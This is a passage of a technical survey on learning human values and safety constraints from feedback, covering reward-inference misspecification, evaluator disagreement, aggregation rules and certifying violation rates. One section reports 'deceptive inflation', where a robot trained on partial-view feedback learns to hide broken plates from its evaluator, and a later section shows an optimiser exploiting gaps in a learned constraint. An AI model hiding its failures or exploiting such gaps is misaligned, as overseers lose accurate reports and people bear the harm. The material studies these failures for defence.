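Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any explanation $(p,R)$ yields the policy with one short extra instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$". Another short instruction, "give 1 to whatever the policy does", turns the policy into the fully rational pair $(p_g,R_\pi)$. Therefore

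$$K(p_g,R_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of those instructions. The true explanation can be simpler than the fully rational one by a few instructions at most. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish the owner's reward from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much longer than these three, because it must include how strong each human bias is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have been found to affect how much they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the part they prove depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one symbol long.

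### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and suggest giving such assumptions to the learner. For example, if a drone player presses "up" and immediately curses, most onlookers would call it a slip. A learner that also treats it as a slip has to assume that the onlookers are right. Yet people disagree about which choices are rational in some well-known puzzles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

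Another response is to tell the learner which kind of mistake people make, though someone must first identify it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming softmax choices made the inferred reward much less accurate when the simulated person was, for example, short-sighted. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of irrationality did much better, even if it had the strength wrong.

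A learner could also study the planner separately, by recording the owner's mistakes while the owner steers to a stated destination in a room with no forbidden cells. This works if the owner has no undisclosed aims in that room and makes the same mistakes in the room with forbidden cells.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows only that learning values requires assumptions. The weak assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out the anti-rational owner, but telling a prohibition from a habit requires much more detailed knowledge of the person.

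### How much error a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed model of the human are harmless when data are unlimited. If the learner assumes a perfect expert, no error is guaranteed to be harmless. A learner that assumes a softmax over the long-run value of each action is much more robust. It still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, though, it can be wrong only about $\beta$, the person's reliability.

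A wrong $\beta$ only rescales an unknown reward, but it can distort a constraint when the reward is known. Suppose the owner chooses between a four-move route through the centre and a six-move detour, with $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 1 for crossing the centre. The central route is better by 1, so the owner takes it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta=0.5$ infers a gap of 2. The detour's two extra moves account for all of that gap, so the inferred penalty is zero.

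The 2022 analysis classified two rewards as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how much two rewards differ. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

They prove that if the policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does under the softmax, even an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person values option A 0.01 more than option B. With $\beta=1$, the person chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A slight habit of picking whatever is on the left could make one person look like the other. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential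 shaping can make a reward larger without changing what the person prefers.

Reward inference is just as sensitive to errors in the discount factor. Suppose someone walks to a shop either directly, which is worth 0.5, or through a park. One possible reward function gives 1 for entering the park. Another gives −89 for entering and 100 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second also comes to $-89+0.9\times100=1$, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can't tell them apart. But if the walker's discount factor is really 0.89, the second makes the park worth 0, and the direct route is better. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities allows a distance of about 0.5 or more between the inferred and true rewards.

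These are worst cases. The park example needs payments about 100 times as large as the preference they explain. If the learner could rule out payments above 10, this kind of shaping could shift the park's value by only about 0.1. Restricting the rewards can therefore help a great deal, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also constructed a bad case. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees one choice, 0.9, and infers that the person prefers high numbers. The person actually prefers low numbers, but people with that preference have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk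 barely changes their overall behaviour. The interval also has to fall exactly where the observed choice does, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the average error in the reward parameters $\theta$ is at most proportional to the error in the human model:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac2c\,D$$

$D$ measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when the likelihood has a sharper peak. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it doesn't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

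The bound on $D$ for particular biases is loose. It comes to 7.3 for four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.89 and an assumed one of 0.9. Even a learner that assumed completely random choices would have a $D$ of at most $\ln4$, about 1.39.

The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a game where they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner inferred the pad's position from their play. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the ten players, then gave the learner a series of assumptions about how people play, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation model. The closer the assumption was to the players' behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

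The two groups' results are compatible because they measure different things. If a person prefers A to B by 0.01 and the learner infers that they prefer B by 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the learner recommends the wrong option. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward, and the landing game had only one unknown number, whereas Skalse and Abate's negative results allow the reward of every move to vary. A constraint with a few known features is much closer to the landing game, provided that those features include everything the person cares about.

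### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can reason well and still mislead the learner by not seeing part of a run. Suppose a kitchen robot must not break plates, and a person labels each run after looking at the floor. One robot breaks a plate in 10% of runs and leaves the pieces where they fall, so the person labels 10% of its runs unsafe. Another breaks plates as often but pushes the pieces under a cupboard, so the person labels all of its runs safe. In comparisons, the person would also prefer a run with hidden pieces to one with visible pieces. Training on this feedback rewards a robot for hiding its failures.

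Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this kind of failure deceptive inflation, meaning that the system's performance looks better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up real performance to make a better impression. The kitchen robot might carry every plate slowly past the person to show that it is intact, even when the person would rather the robot cleared the kitchen quickly.

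One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. If the person sees $o$ and thinks that outcome $h$ happened with probability $B(h\mid o)$, the learner can treat the feedback as a judgement of

$$\sum_h B(h\mid o)\,R(h)$$

The kitchen example has three outcomes: an intact plate, a broken plate with visible pieces, and a broken plate with hidden pieces. If the person believes that a clean floor means an intact plate, their feedback reveals only the values of the first two outcomes. The learner can work out the third if it assumes that a broken plate is equally bad wherever the pieces are. Without such an assumption, the outcome with hidden pieces could have any value, no matter how many runs the person judges.

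The learner can also be wrong about what the person believes. Suppose a broken plate is worth −10 and an intact one 0, and a suspicious person thinks that a clean floor hides a broken plate 10% of the time. That person values a clean floor at −1. A learner that assumes the person takes a clean floor to mean an intact plate will wrongly infer that the person values intact plates at −1.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

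A robot can sometimes detect that its model is wrong. Xie and colleagues' certificate for corrections is one example. The more general check in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* works by having the robot estimate $\beta$ together with the person's objective $\theta$. After each human input $u$, it updates its belief about both:

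$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

The estimate of $\beta$ falls when the inputs look random under every objective. For example, a person might keep pushing a robot's arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for distance from the table.

Suppose the passenger's speed limit is 35 on wet days and 65 on dry ones, half the days are wet, and the car records only speed. If the car tries speeds between 40 and 60, the passenger says "slower" half the time at every speed. A single limit can fit this feedback only if $\beta$ is close to zero. But if the car always drives at 50, a limit of exactly 50 fits perfectly well. The robot therefore needs varied input to detect the missing feature, and a more flexible model needs more of it because it can fit more of the inputs individually.

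A low $\beta$ could also mean that the passenger is careless. Repeating the question under the same conditions can help distinguish the two, because only an attentive passenger gives the same answer on every wet day.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. In one, the same person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests were essentially the same but worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those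 decisions are debatable.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared people's consistency with a random baseline. They grouped the requests by type of harm and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a group. They then divided this by the average variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a type of harm as within a random group. Most people's ratios were below 1, but the ratios were widely spread. The ratio is a rough measure of inconsistency, since requests about the same type of harm can differ in how harmful they are.

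The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency didn't simply cancel out. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% of requests seems to combine these two counts.

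But consistency doesn't show that a person is right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test. The person who never looks under the cupboard will pass too, and estimating $\beta$ wouldn't reveal the problem, because "a clean floor is safe" explains all of that person's labels. Disagreement between people can expose such differences in interpretation, but it raises other problems.

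### More labels from the same evaluator

Suppose the kitchen robot breaks a plate in 10% of runs, one broken plate in five ends up out of sight, and the budget allows breakages in 9% of runs. The evaluator then labels 8% of runs unsafe on average. The table shows the 95% interval around a typical estimate.

| Labels | Interval for the share of unsafe runs | Includes the true 10%? | Entirely within the 9% budget? |
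|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% to 13.3% | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 6.3% to 9.7% | No | No |
| 10,000 | 7.5% to 8.5% | No | Yes |

With 100 labels, the learner's interval is wide and still contains the true value. Increasing the number of labels to 10,000 narrows the interval around a wrong value, so the learner assigns high confidence to the false conclusion that the robot respects the limit.

Looking under the cupboard is a different kind of check, and it needs far fewer observations. About 2.2% of the runs that the evaluator labels safe involve a hidden broken plate, so someone who looks after 137 of those runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

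## When evaluators disagree

Asking several people can expose a mistake that one evaluator makes every time, but it can also produce a split vote. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people which of two runs by a cleaning robot is more acceptable. In one run, the robot enters a bedroom whose door is ajar, and in the other it stays out. Each run gets 500 votes.

Evaluators may disagree about whether a robot should clean bedrooms because they are all unsure and might answer differently tomorrow. Or half may firmly believe that robots should stay out of bedrooms, while the other half firmly want the robot to clean every room. It may also be that nobody has a view, and people picked at random because the form had no other option. A developer who knew the cause could average out the noise in the first case, let each household set its own rule in the second, or ask a better question in the third.

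### What a forced choice hides

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases, however many people vote. They describe each person's view of a question by two numbers. The first, $a$, is the probability that the person has no preference. The other, $m$, is the probability that the person prefers "goes in" minus the probability that they prefer "stays out". Across the population,

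$$\mu=\mathbb E[m],\qquad \tau=\operatorname{Var}(m),\qquad \alpha=\mathbb E[a]$$

Here $\mu$ is the average preference and $\alpha$ is the share of answers that don't reflect a real preference. The variance $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement, the differences between people that would remain if each answered many times.

If people without a preference pick at random, the probability of a vote for going in is $(1+\mu)/2$. The votes therefore determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ fit them equally well as long as

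$$\alpha\le1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

Even a clear majority can come from very different mixes of opinion. If 70% vote for going in, then $\mu=0.4$. Everyone might lean that way and choose it 70% of the time, or 70% might be certain that the robot may go in and 30% certain that it may not. It's also possible that 40% are in favour and the other 60% have no view and split their votes evenly, in which case nobody objects.

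### Asking twice and accepting no answer

The developer can tell the cases apart by changing the form to ask the same person the same question twice and to include a "no preference" button.

| | Everyone is unsure | Two certain camps | Nobody has a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for going in | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same person gives two different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
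| People press "no preference" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeats measure $\tau$ exactly. If we count the two answers as +1 and −1, the product of one person's two answers averages $m^2$, which comes to $\mu^2+\tau$ across the population. For two different people the product averages $\mu^2$. Two answers differ with a probability of half of one minus the average product, so

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

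If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their own answer 20% of the time, the gap between the two rates is 0.3 and $\tau$ is 0.6. The button then measures $\alpha$ directly.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are related only through the person's views. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look more certain than they are, so the developer should leave time between the questions.

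Guesses may also favor one side. Suppose 30% of people want the robot to go in, 30% want it to stay out and 40% have no view. If everyone without a view picks the run where it stays out because that looks safer, staying out gets 70% of the votes, although the people with views are evenly split. A developer who doesn't know how people guess can't work out even the average preference from forced votes.

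The button combines "both runs are equally acceptable" with "I can't compare them", and separating those takes two buttons. People also use such an option inconsistently. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, a 2019 paper, describes an FBI follow-up study in which 72 forensic examiners reassessed 25 items. They repeated 90% of their exclusions but only 68% of their "inconclusive" answers. Repeating questions with the button would show whether some people are consistently more likely to abstain than others.

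### The price of knowing why people disagree

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for acting on these measurements. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the developer should collect richer answers. If it isn't but $\tau$ is above its own threshold, the developer should personalise the behaviour. Otherwise, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. To choose correctly for all of $Q$ questions with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to collect, for each question,

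$$\frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}\ \text{single labels},\qquad \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}\ \text{repeat pairs},\qquad \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}\ \text{labels with abstention}$$

For 100 questions, $\Gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, each question needs about 120,000 single labels, 30,000 repeat pairs and 1,900 labels with abstention. That is about 182,000 answers per question and 18 million in all. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 152,000 hours.

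These numbers are much larger than necessary. The repeat pairs also contain single answers, which the method doesn't use to estimate $\mu$. The bound assumes that an error in $\mu$ has its largest possible effect, but on an evenly split question an error of 0.05 shifts the estimate of $\tau$ by only 0.0025. In simulations with values at least 0.13 from the thresholds, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single labels and at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels with abstention per question, and the rule's choices were reliable.

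That is still about 700 answers per question, far too many for a dataset with thousands of prompts. The method needs this many because it treats every question separately, so a thousand answers about bedrooms don't reduce the number needed about bathrooms. In practice, a learner has to share information across questions by assuming that people's answers to different questions are related.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, do this with pairs of answers from the same person, which can be about different prompts. They train a model to predict both answers together. For any comparison, the model can then estimate $J_1$, the probability that one person would choose the first response twice, and $J_2$, the probability that the person would choose it once and then switch. The quantity

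$$J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$$

is the variance, across people, of the probability of choosing the first response. If everyone has a preference, it equals $\tau/4$. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the estimate is only as good as the model's guess about how answers to different questions go together.

### Why people keep disagreeing

Persistent disagreement can come from a consistent misreading of the instructions as well as from a difference in values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of disagreement. Some annotators misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for better training and quality control. Sometimes the written policy is ambiguous, so the developer should clarify it. For instance, a ban on offensive language may not specify whether a lesson can quote such language. And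 some annotators hold different views about what is harmful, so someone has to decide how to accommodate them.

Disagreement caused by ambiguity is hard to separate from disagreement over values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing one group's view of it. A majority vote treats all three sources of disagreement the same way.

Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each annotator's existing labels to find out what that person objects to. They first used a language model to compile 483 safety-relevant concepts, such as ammunition, and marked about ten as present in each text. Each annotator's model learns which concepts, alone or in combination, lead that person to label a text unsafe, and treats a text as safe by default. Because the concepts recur across texts, a label on one text helps predict the same person's label on another.

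The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with more than 80% accuracy. When applied to human ratings of chatbot conversations, they revealed where annotators had misread the instructions and where demographic groups differed systematically in what they treated as unsafe. But the list of concepts limits what the method can find. If an annotator objects to a sarcastic tone and no concept on the list covers tone, the model will attribute the objection to something else or miss it.

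### What pooled comparisons add up to

Most developers pool all annotators' comparisons and fit one reward with the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, this ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, so options that win more often get higher rewards.

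An option can lose most comparisons and still be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 20, mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 units on average. A chatbot trained on pooled comparisons would still learn to leave it out, because most users prefer that.

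The Borda count depends on where each person ranks an option, so it gives too little weight to extreme harms and benefits. A reply that is disastrous for someone can do no worse than come last in that person's ranking. Pooling ranks options by their average value when differences between people affect every option in the same way, like random noise. We can seldom expect this for a constraint, because harmful behaviour often affects some people much more than others.

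The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport. They can better help their favourite reply win by always voting against its closest rival, even when that rival is their actual second choice.

The ranking can depend on which options the developer happens to include. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average |
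|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average and wins the Borda count if response 3 makes up 2% of the responses that people compare. If that share rises to 4%, response 1 wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Unlimited data would not prevent this. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, including the top choice for 136.

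### What averages require

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the average reward from the same data, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of noisy choice. Without information about who gave which answer, the learner can't even rank the options by average reward. A broad class of estimators, including most practical methods, also can't recover how much rewards vary between people.

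If one person of every type labels each comparison, the learner can find the average, but at a price. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, let $\Delta_u$ be the advantage of option 2 over option 1 for type $u$. That type is $e^{\Delta_u}$ times as likely to choose option 2 as option 1. Multiplying across types gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose option 2})}{P(\text{all choose option 1})}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}$$

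The unanimous answers therefore give the total advantage, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a method that trains a policy directly on such data is guaranteed to find the right one only if it discards every comparison on which people disagree. With ten types, each nearly indifferent, only about one comparison in 500 would be unanimous. Learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them avoids this waste but requires knowing the types and training several models.

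Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility anonymous comparisons can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably people choose. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

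$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta=5$, this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose 20% of people gain 1 from option X and nothing from any other option, while the remaining 80% gain 0.1 from every option except X. Comparisons between X and any other option come out almost exactly 50–50, because a few people with strong preferences balance many with weak ones. Comparisons between the other options are also 50–50. If there are many options, a learner can therefore find X only by luck, even though X is worth 0.2 on average and the others only 0.08.

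The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, since near-certain answers give little information about how strong a preference is. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that people prefer at least half the time to any other mix, achieves the bound. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, roughly twice the minimum. When the developer also limits how far the model may move from its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer selects pairs.

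### Whose limit should the machine respect?

Suppose a robot plays alerts in an office where five people work. The loudest volumes they accept are 0.30, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. Even with exact measurements of these limits, the robot needs a rule for combining them.

| Rule | Loudest permitted volume |
|---|---|
| Average of the five limits | 0.60 |
| A majority must accept | 0.65 |
| Everyone must accept | 0.30 |

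An average gives everyone some influence. If the robot averages costs instead of limits, it can also account for how badly a violation affects each person. Suppose each person's cost is zero at their limit and rises or falls by the same amount with each step above or below it. The average cost then reaches zero at 0.60. If the person with the limit of 0.30 has a hearing condition that multiplies their cost per step by ten, the robot would have to stay below about 0.41. But the robot needs a common scale to compare people's costs, and the softmax can't distinguish someone who cares more from someone who answers more decisively.

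The majority's limit is harder to manipulate than the average. If the person who accepts 0.75 claims to accept 1.00, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.65, but the majority's limit doesn't change. One careless evaluator can't move it far either. But the robot may hurt the same person every day because four colleagues don't mind the noise.

Following the strictest person makes the most sense for a hard constraint, when the harm is serious and nobody should have to bear it for others' convenience. Comparisons alone can't support this rule, because they leave the zero point of each person's reward scale unknown and so can't show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Absolute safety labels supply the missing zero points.

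The strictest limit is also very sensitive to mistakes. If each evaluator wrongly rejects an acceptable run 5% of the time, the probability that at least one of 20 evaluators rejects it is 64%, and with 100 evaluators it is over 99%. If the developer asks each objector again and counts only repeated objections, the figure for 20 evaluators falls to about 5%, provided the mistakes are independent. The rule also depends on who is in the sample. To have a 95% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 1% of the population, the developer needs 299 randomly chosen people.

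A compromise is to require that, say, 95% of people accept the behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule of this kind on a dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. They estimated a range of scores for each response and judged the response by the bottom 1% of its range. A standard pooled reward, which gives each response a single score, scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The cautious rule reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

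Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of how to combine people's rewards as a social and policy question. More feedback can narrow the estimate of each person's limit, but it can't determine whose limit should count.

### When people share the limit but not the goal

The choice matters less if people want different things but agree about what is unsafe. Demonstrations from experts with different goals can reveal a limit they share, and Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, show when pooled comparisons can do the same. In their model, everyone applies the same penalty $K$ to each unsafe action, on top of personal rewards. For runs of $L$ steps, everybody prefers every safe run to every unsafe one if

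$$K>2L\max|r_{\text{user}}|$$

If runs last 100 steps and personal rewards stay between −1 and 1 at each step, two runs can differ by at most 200 in total personal reward, so a penalty above 200 is enough to make every evaluator rank every safe run above every unsafe one. A single reward learned from unlimited pooled comparisons will then also rank the runs this way.

The learned reward still reflects the evaluators' own goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all runs exactly as that group does. In a test where most of the data came from people who wanted a simulated robot to stay slow, the reward favoured safe runs but also slow ones. If a developer adds such a reward to a new task that requires speed, the robot will be safe but do the task badly.

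To avoid this, Lin and Brown learn a range of skills from the comparisons instead of a single reward. A higher-level policy then chooses among those skills to do the new task. In simulations, this greatly reduced safety violations without an explicit safety signal, and it performed about as well as methods trained with the true costs. The approach depends on all evaluators using the same threshold. The five people in the office use different ones, so no penalty of any size would make them agree about an alert at 0.5.

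### How many people should judge each case?

Developers often collect three to five labels per item. If a fifth of the population objects to a reply, five randomly chosen raters will include no objectors 33% of the time and a majority of objectors only 6% of the time. With 20 raters, the chance of missing the objectors falls to about 1%, but a developer with a fixed number of labels can then label only a quarter as many replies.

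Several studies have looked for the best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item when the aim is to tell which of two models behaves more like the human raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings from distributions fitted to real data. They found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item on fewer items could give more reproducible results. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that about 1,000 labels in total could be enough with a suitable measure and more than ten raters per item.

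Both studies treated each item's ratings as independent of the ratings of other items. In practice, the same people rate many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took this into account by drawing repeated samples from three datasets that record who gave each rating:

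- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged every one for safety.
- The Stanford Toxicity dataset has 107,620 comments from social media, which 17,280 raters judged in batches of 20.
- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

Each simulation compared two artificial models, one that reproduced the human ratings and one that did so with a random 20% or 30% of its answers altered. The researchers looked for the fewest human labels a standard statistical test needed to tell the two apart. When they tracked raters, each sampled person rated a whole set of items. Otherwise, they drew new raters for every item. The table shows the results for two measures, one that uses only the most common label for each item and one that compares the whole spread of labels.

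| Dataset | Raters tracked? | Most common label, 30% altered | Most common label, 20% altered | Spread of labels, 30% altered | Spread of labels, 20% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | No | 5,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES | Yes | 5,000 | More than 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | No | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity | Yes | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| D3code | No | 10,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

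The earlier figure of 1,000 labels therefore holds when the difference between the models is large and the measure uses the whole spread of labels. For the smaller difference, tracking raters raises the requirement to 2,500 labels in both datasets where Pandita and colleagues tested it. Keeping only each item's most common label requires many more labels on DICES and D3code because it discards the minority's answers.

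The best number of raters per item varied widely. On DICES with tracked raters, comparing the spread of labels worked best with 100 raters per item, while on Toxicity, using the most common label worked best with one. This may be partly because Toxicity has only five ratings per comment, so a simulation with 100 raters has to reuse the same five people. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the results looked more like those for Toxicity.

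A small calculation shows why tracking matters. Suppose raters differ in harshness with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each label has additional independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $R$ raters give $n$ labels in all, divided equally between them, the average rating has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{R}+\frac{0.5^2}{n}}$$

With 1,000 labels from ten raters, the true error is 0.035, but it appears to be only 0.016 if the developer ignores who gave which label. Even if the same ten people labeled a million items, the true error would not fall below 0.032. Spreading the original 1,000 labels over 100 people reduces it to 0.019.

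## From an estimated constraint to safe behaviour

Even after a developer has decided whose limit counts and collected plenty of labels, the agent acts on an estimate of that limit. The estimate can be right in nearly every case people checked and still lead to constant violations, because an agent searching for the most reward will find the cases where the estimate wrongly permits a high-reward action.

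### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a courier robot can choose among 10,000 delivery plans. A thousand of them are forbidden short cuts through people's gardens, and every short cut is faster than every permitted route. The learned constraint allows all 9,000 permitted plans and blocks 990 short cuts, but it wrongly allows the other ten. On randomly chosen plans, it is right 99.9% of the time. The robot takes the fastest plan that the constraint allows, which is always one of those ten, so it cuts through a garden on every delivery.

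The more plans the robot considers, the more likely it is to break the limit. If it considers only $n$ randomly drawn plans, it breaks the limit whenever they include a missed short cut, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$.

| Plans considered | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

A constraint that worked well with a weak planner can therefore fail with a stronger one, although nothing about the constraint has changed.

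A guarantee returns if the agent can't stray too far from the behaviour that people checked. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the test draws plan $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability that the robot chooses it, and $e(x)$ equal to 1 where the constraint is wrong and 0 elsewhere. If the robot never makes any plan more than $C$ times as likely as the test did, then

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\,e(x)\;\le\;C\sum_x D(x)\,e(x)$$

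so its error rate is at most $C$ times the test's. A robot that always picks one plan has $C=10{,}000$, and the bound is useless. A robot that picks at random among the 1,000 fastest plans the constraint allows has $C=10$, and it breaks the limit on exactly 1% of deliveries. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model works in this way. At the strength that limits any response to 2.7 times its original probability, an error rate of 0.1% on the reference model's responses can rise to at most 0.27%.

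The alternative is an estimate that is accurate everywhere, not just on average. If the estimated cost of an action is never more than $\varepsilon$ below the true cost, the estimated discounted total is never more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ too low. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that keeps its estimated total within 0.4 will respect a true budget of 0.5. A hard constraint has no budget to tighten, so the estimate has to separate forbidden from permitted actions wherever the agent might go.

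Developers can also use the search to find the errors. In a simulator, the robot proposes the plan it ranks highest, a person labels it, and the learner corrects the constraint. Ten labels would remove all ten missed short cuts, whereas labelling random plans would take about 29,000 labels on average. Real constraints may have far more than ten gaps, and the simulator has to contain the situations where those gaps matter. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If a vase later stands in the way, the training data fit equally well whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral.

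### Certifying that violations are rare

Testing the finished agent gets round part of this problem, because the test covers the behaviour that the agent actually chooses. Suppose the developer draws $n$ situations at random from those the agent will meet, and a reliable judge finds no violation in any run. If the true violation rate is $p$, a clean record like this has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

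$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 25 hours of labelling at 30 seconds per run. Measuring an arbitrary rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes far more labels, about 1.8 million using Hoeffding's inequality.

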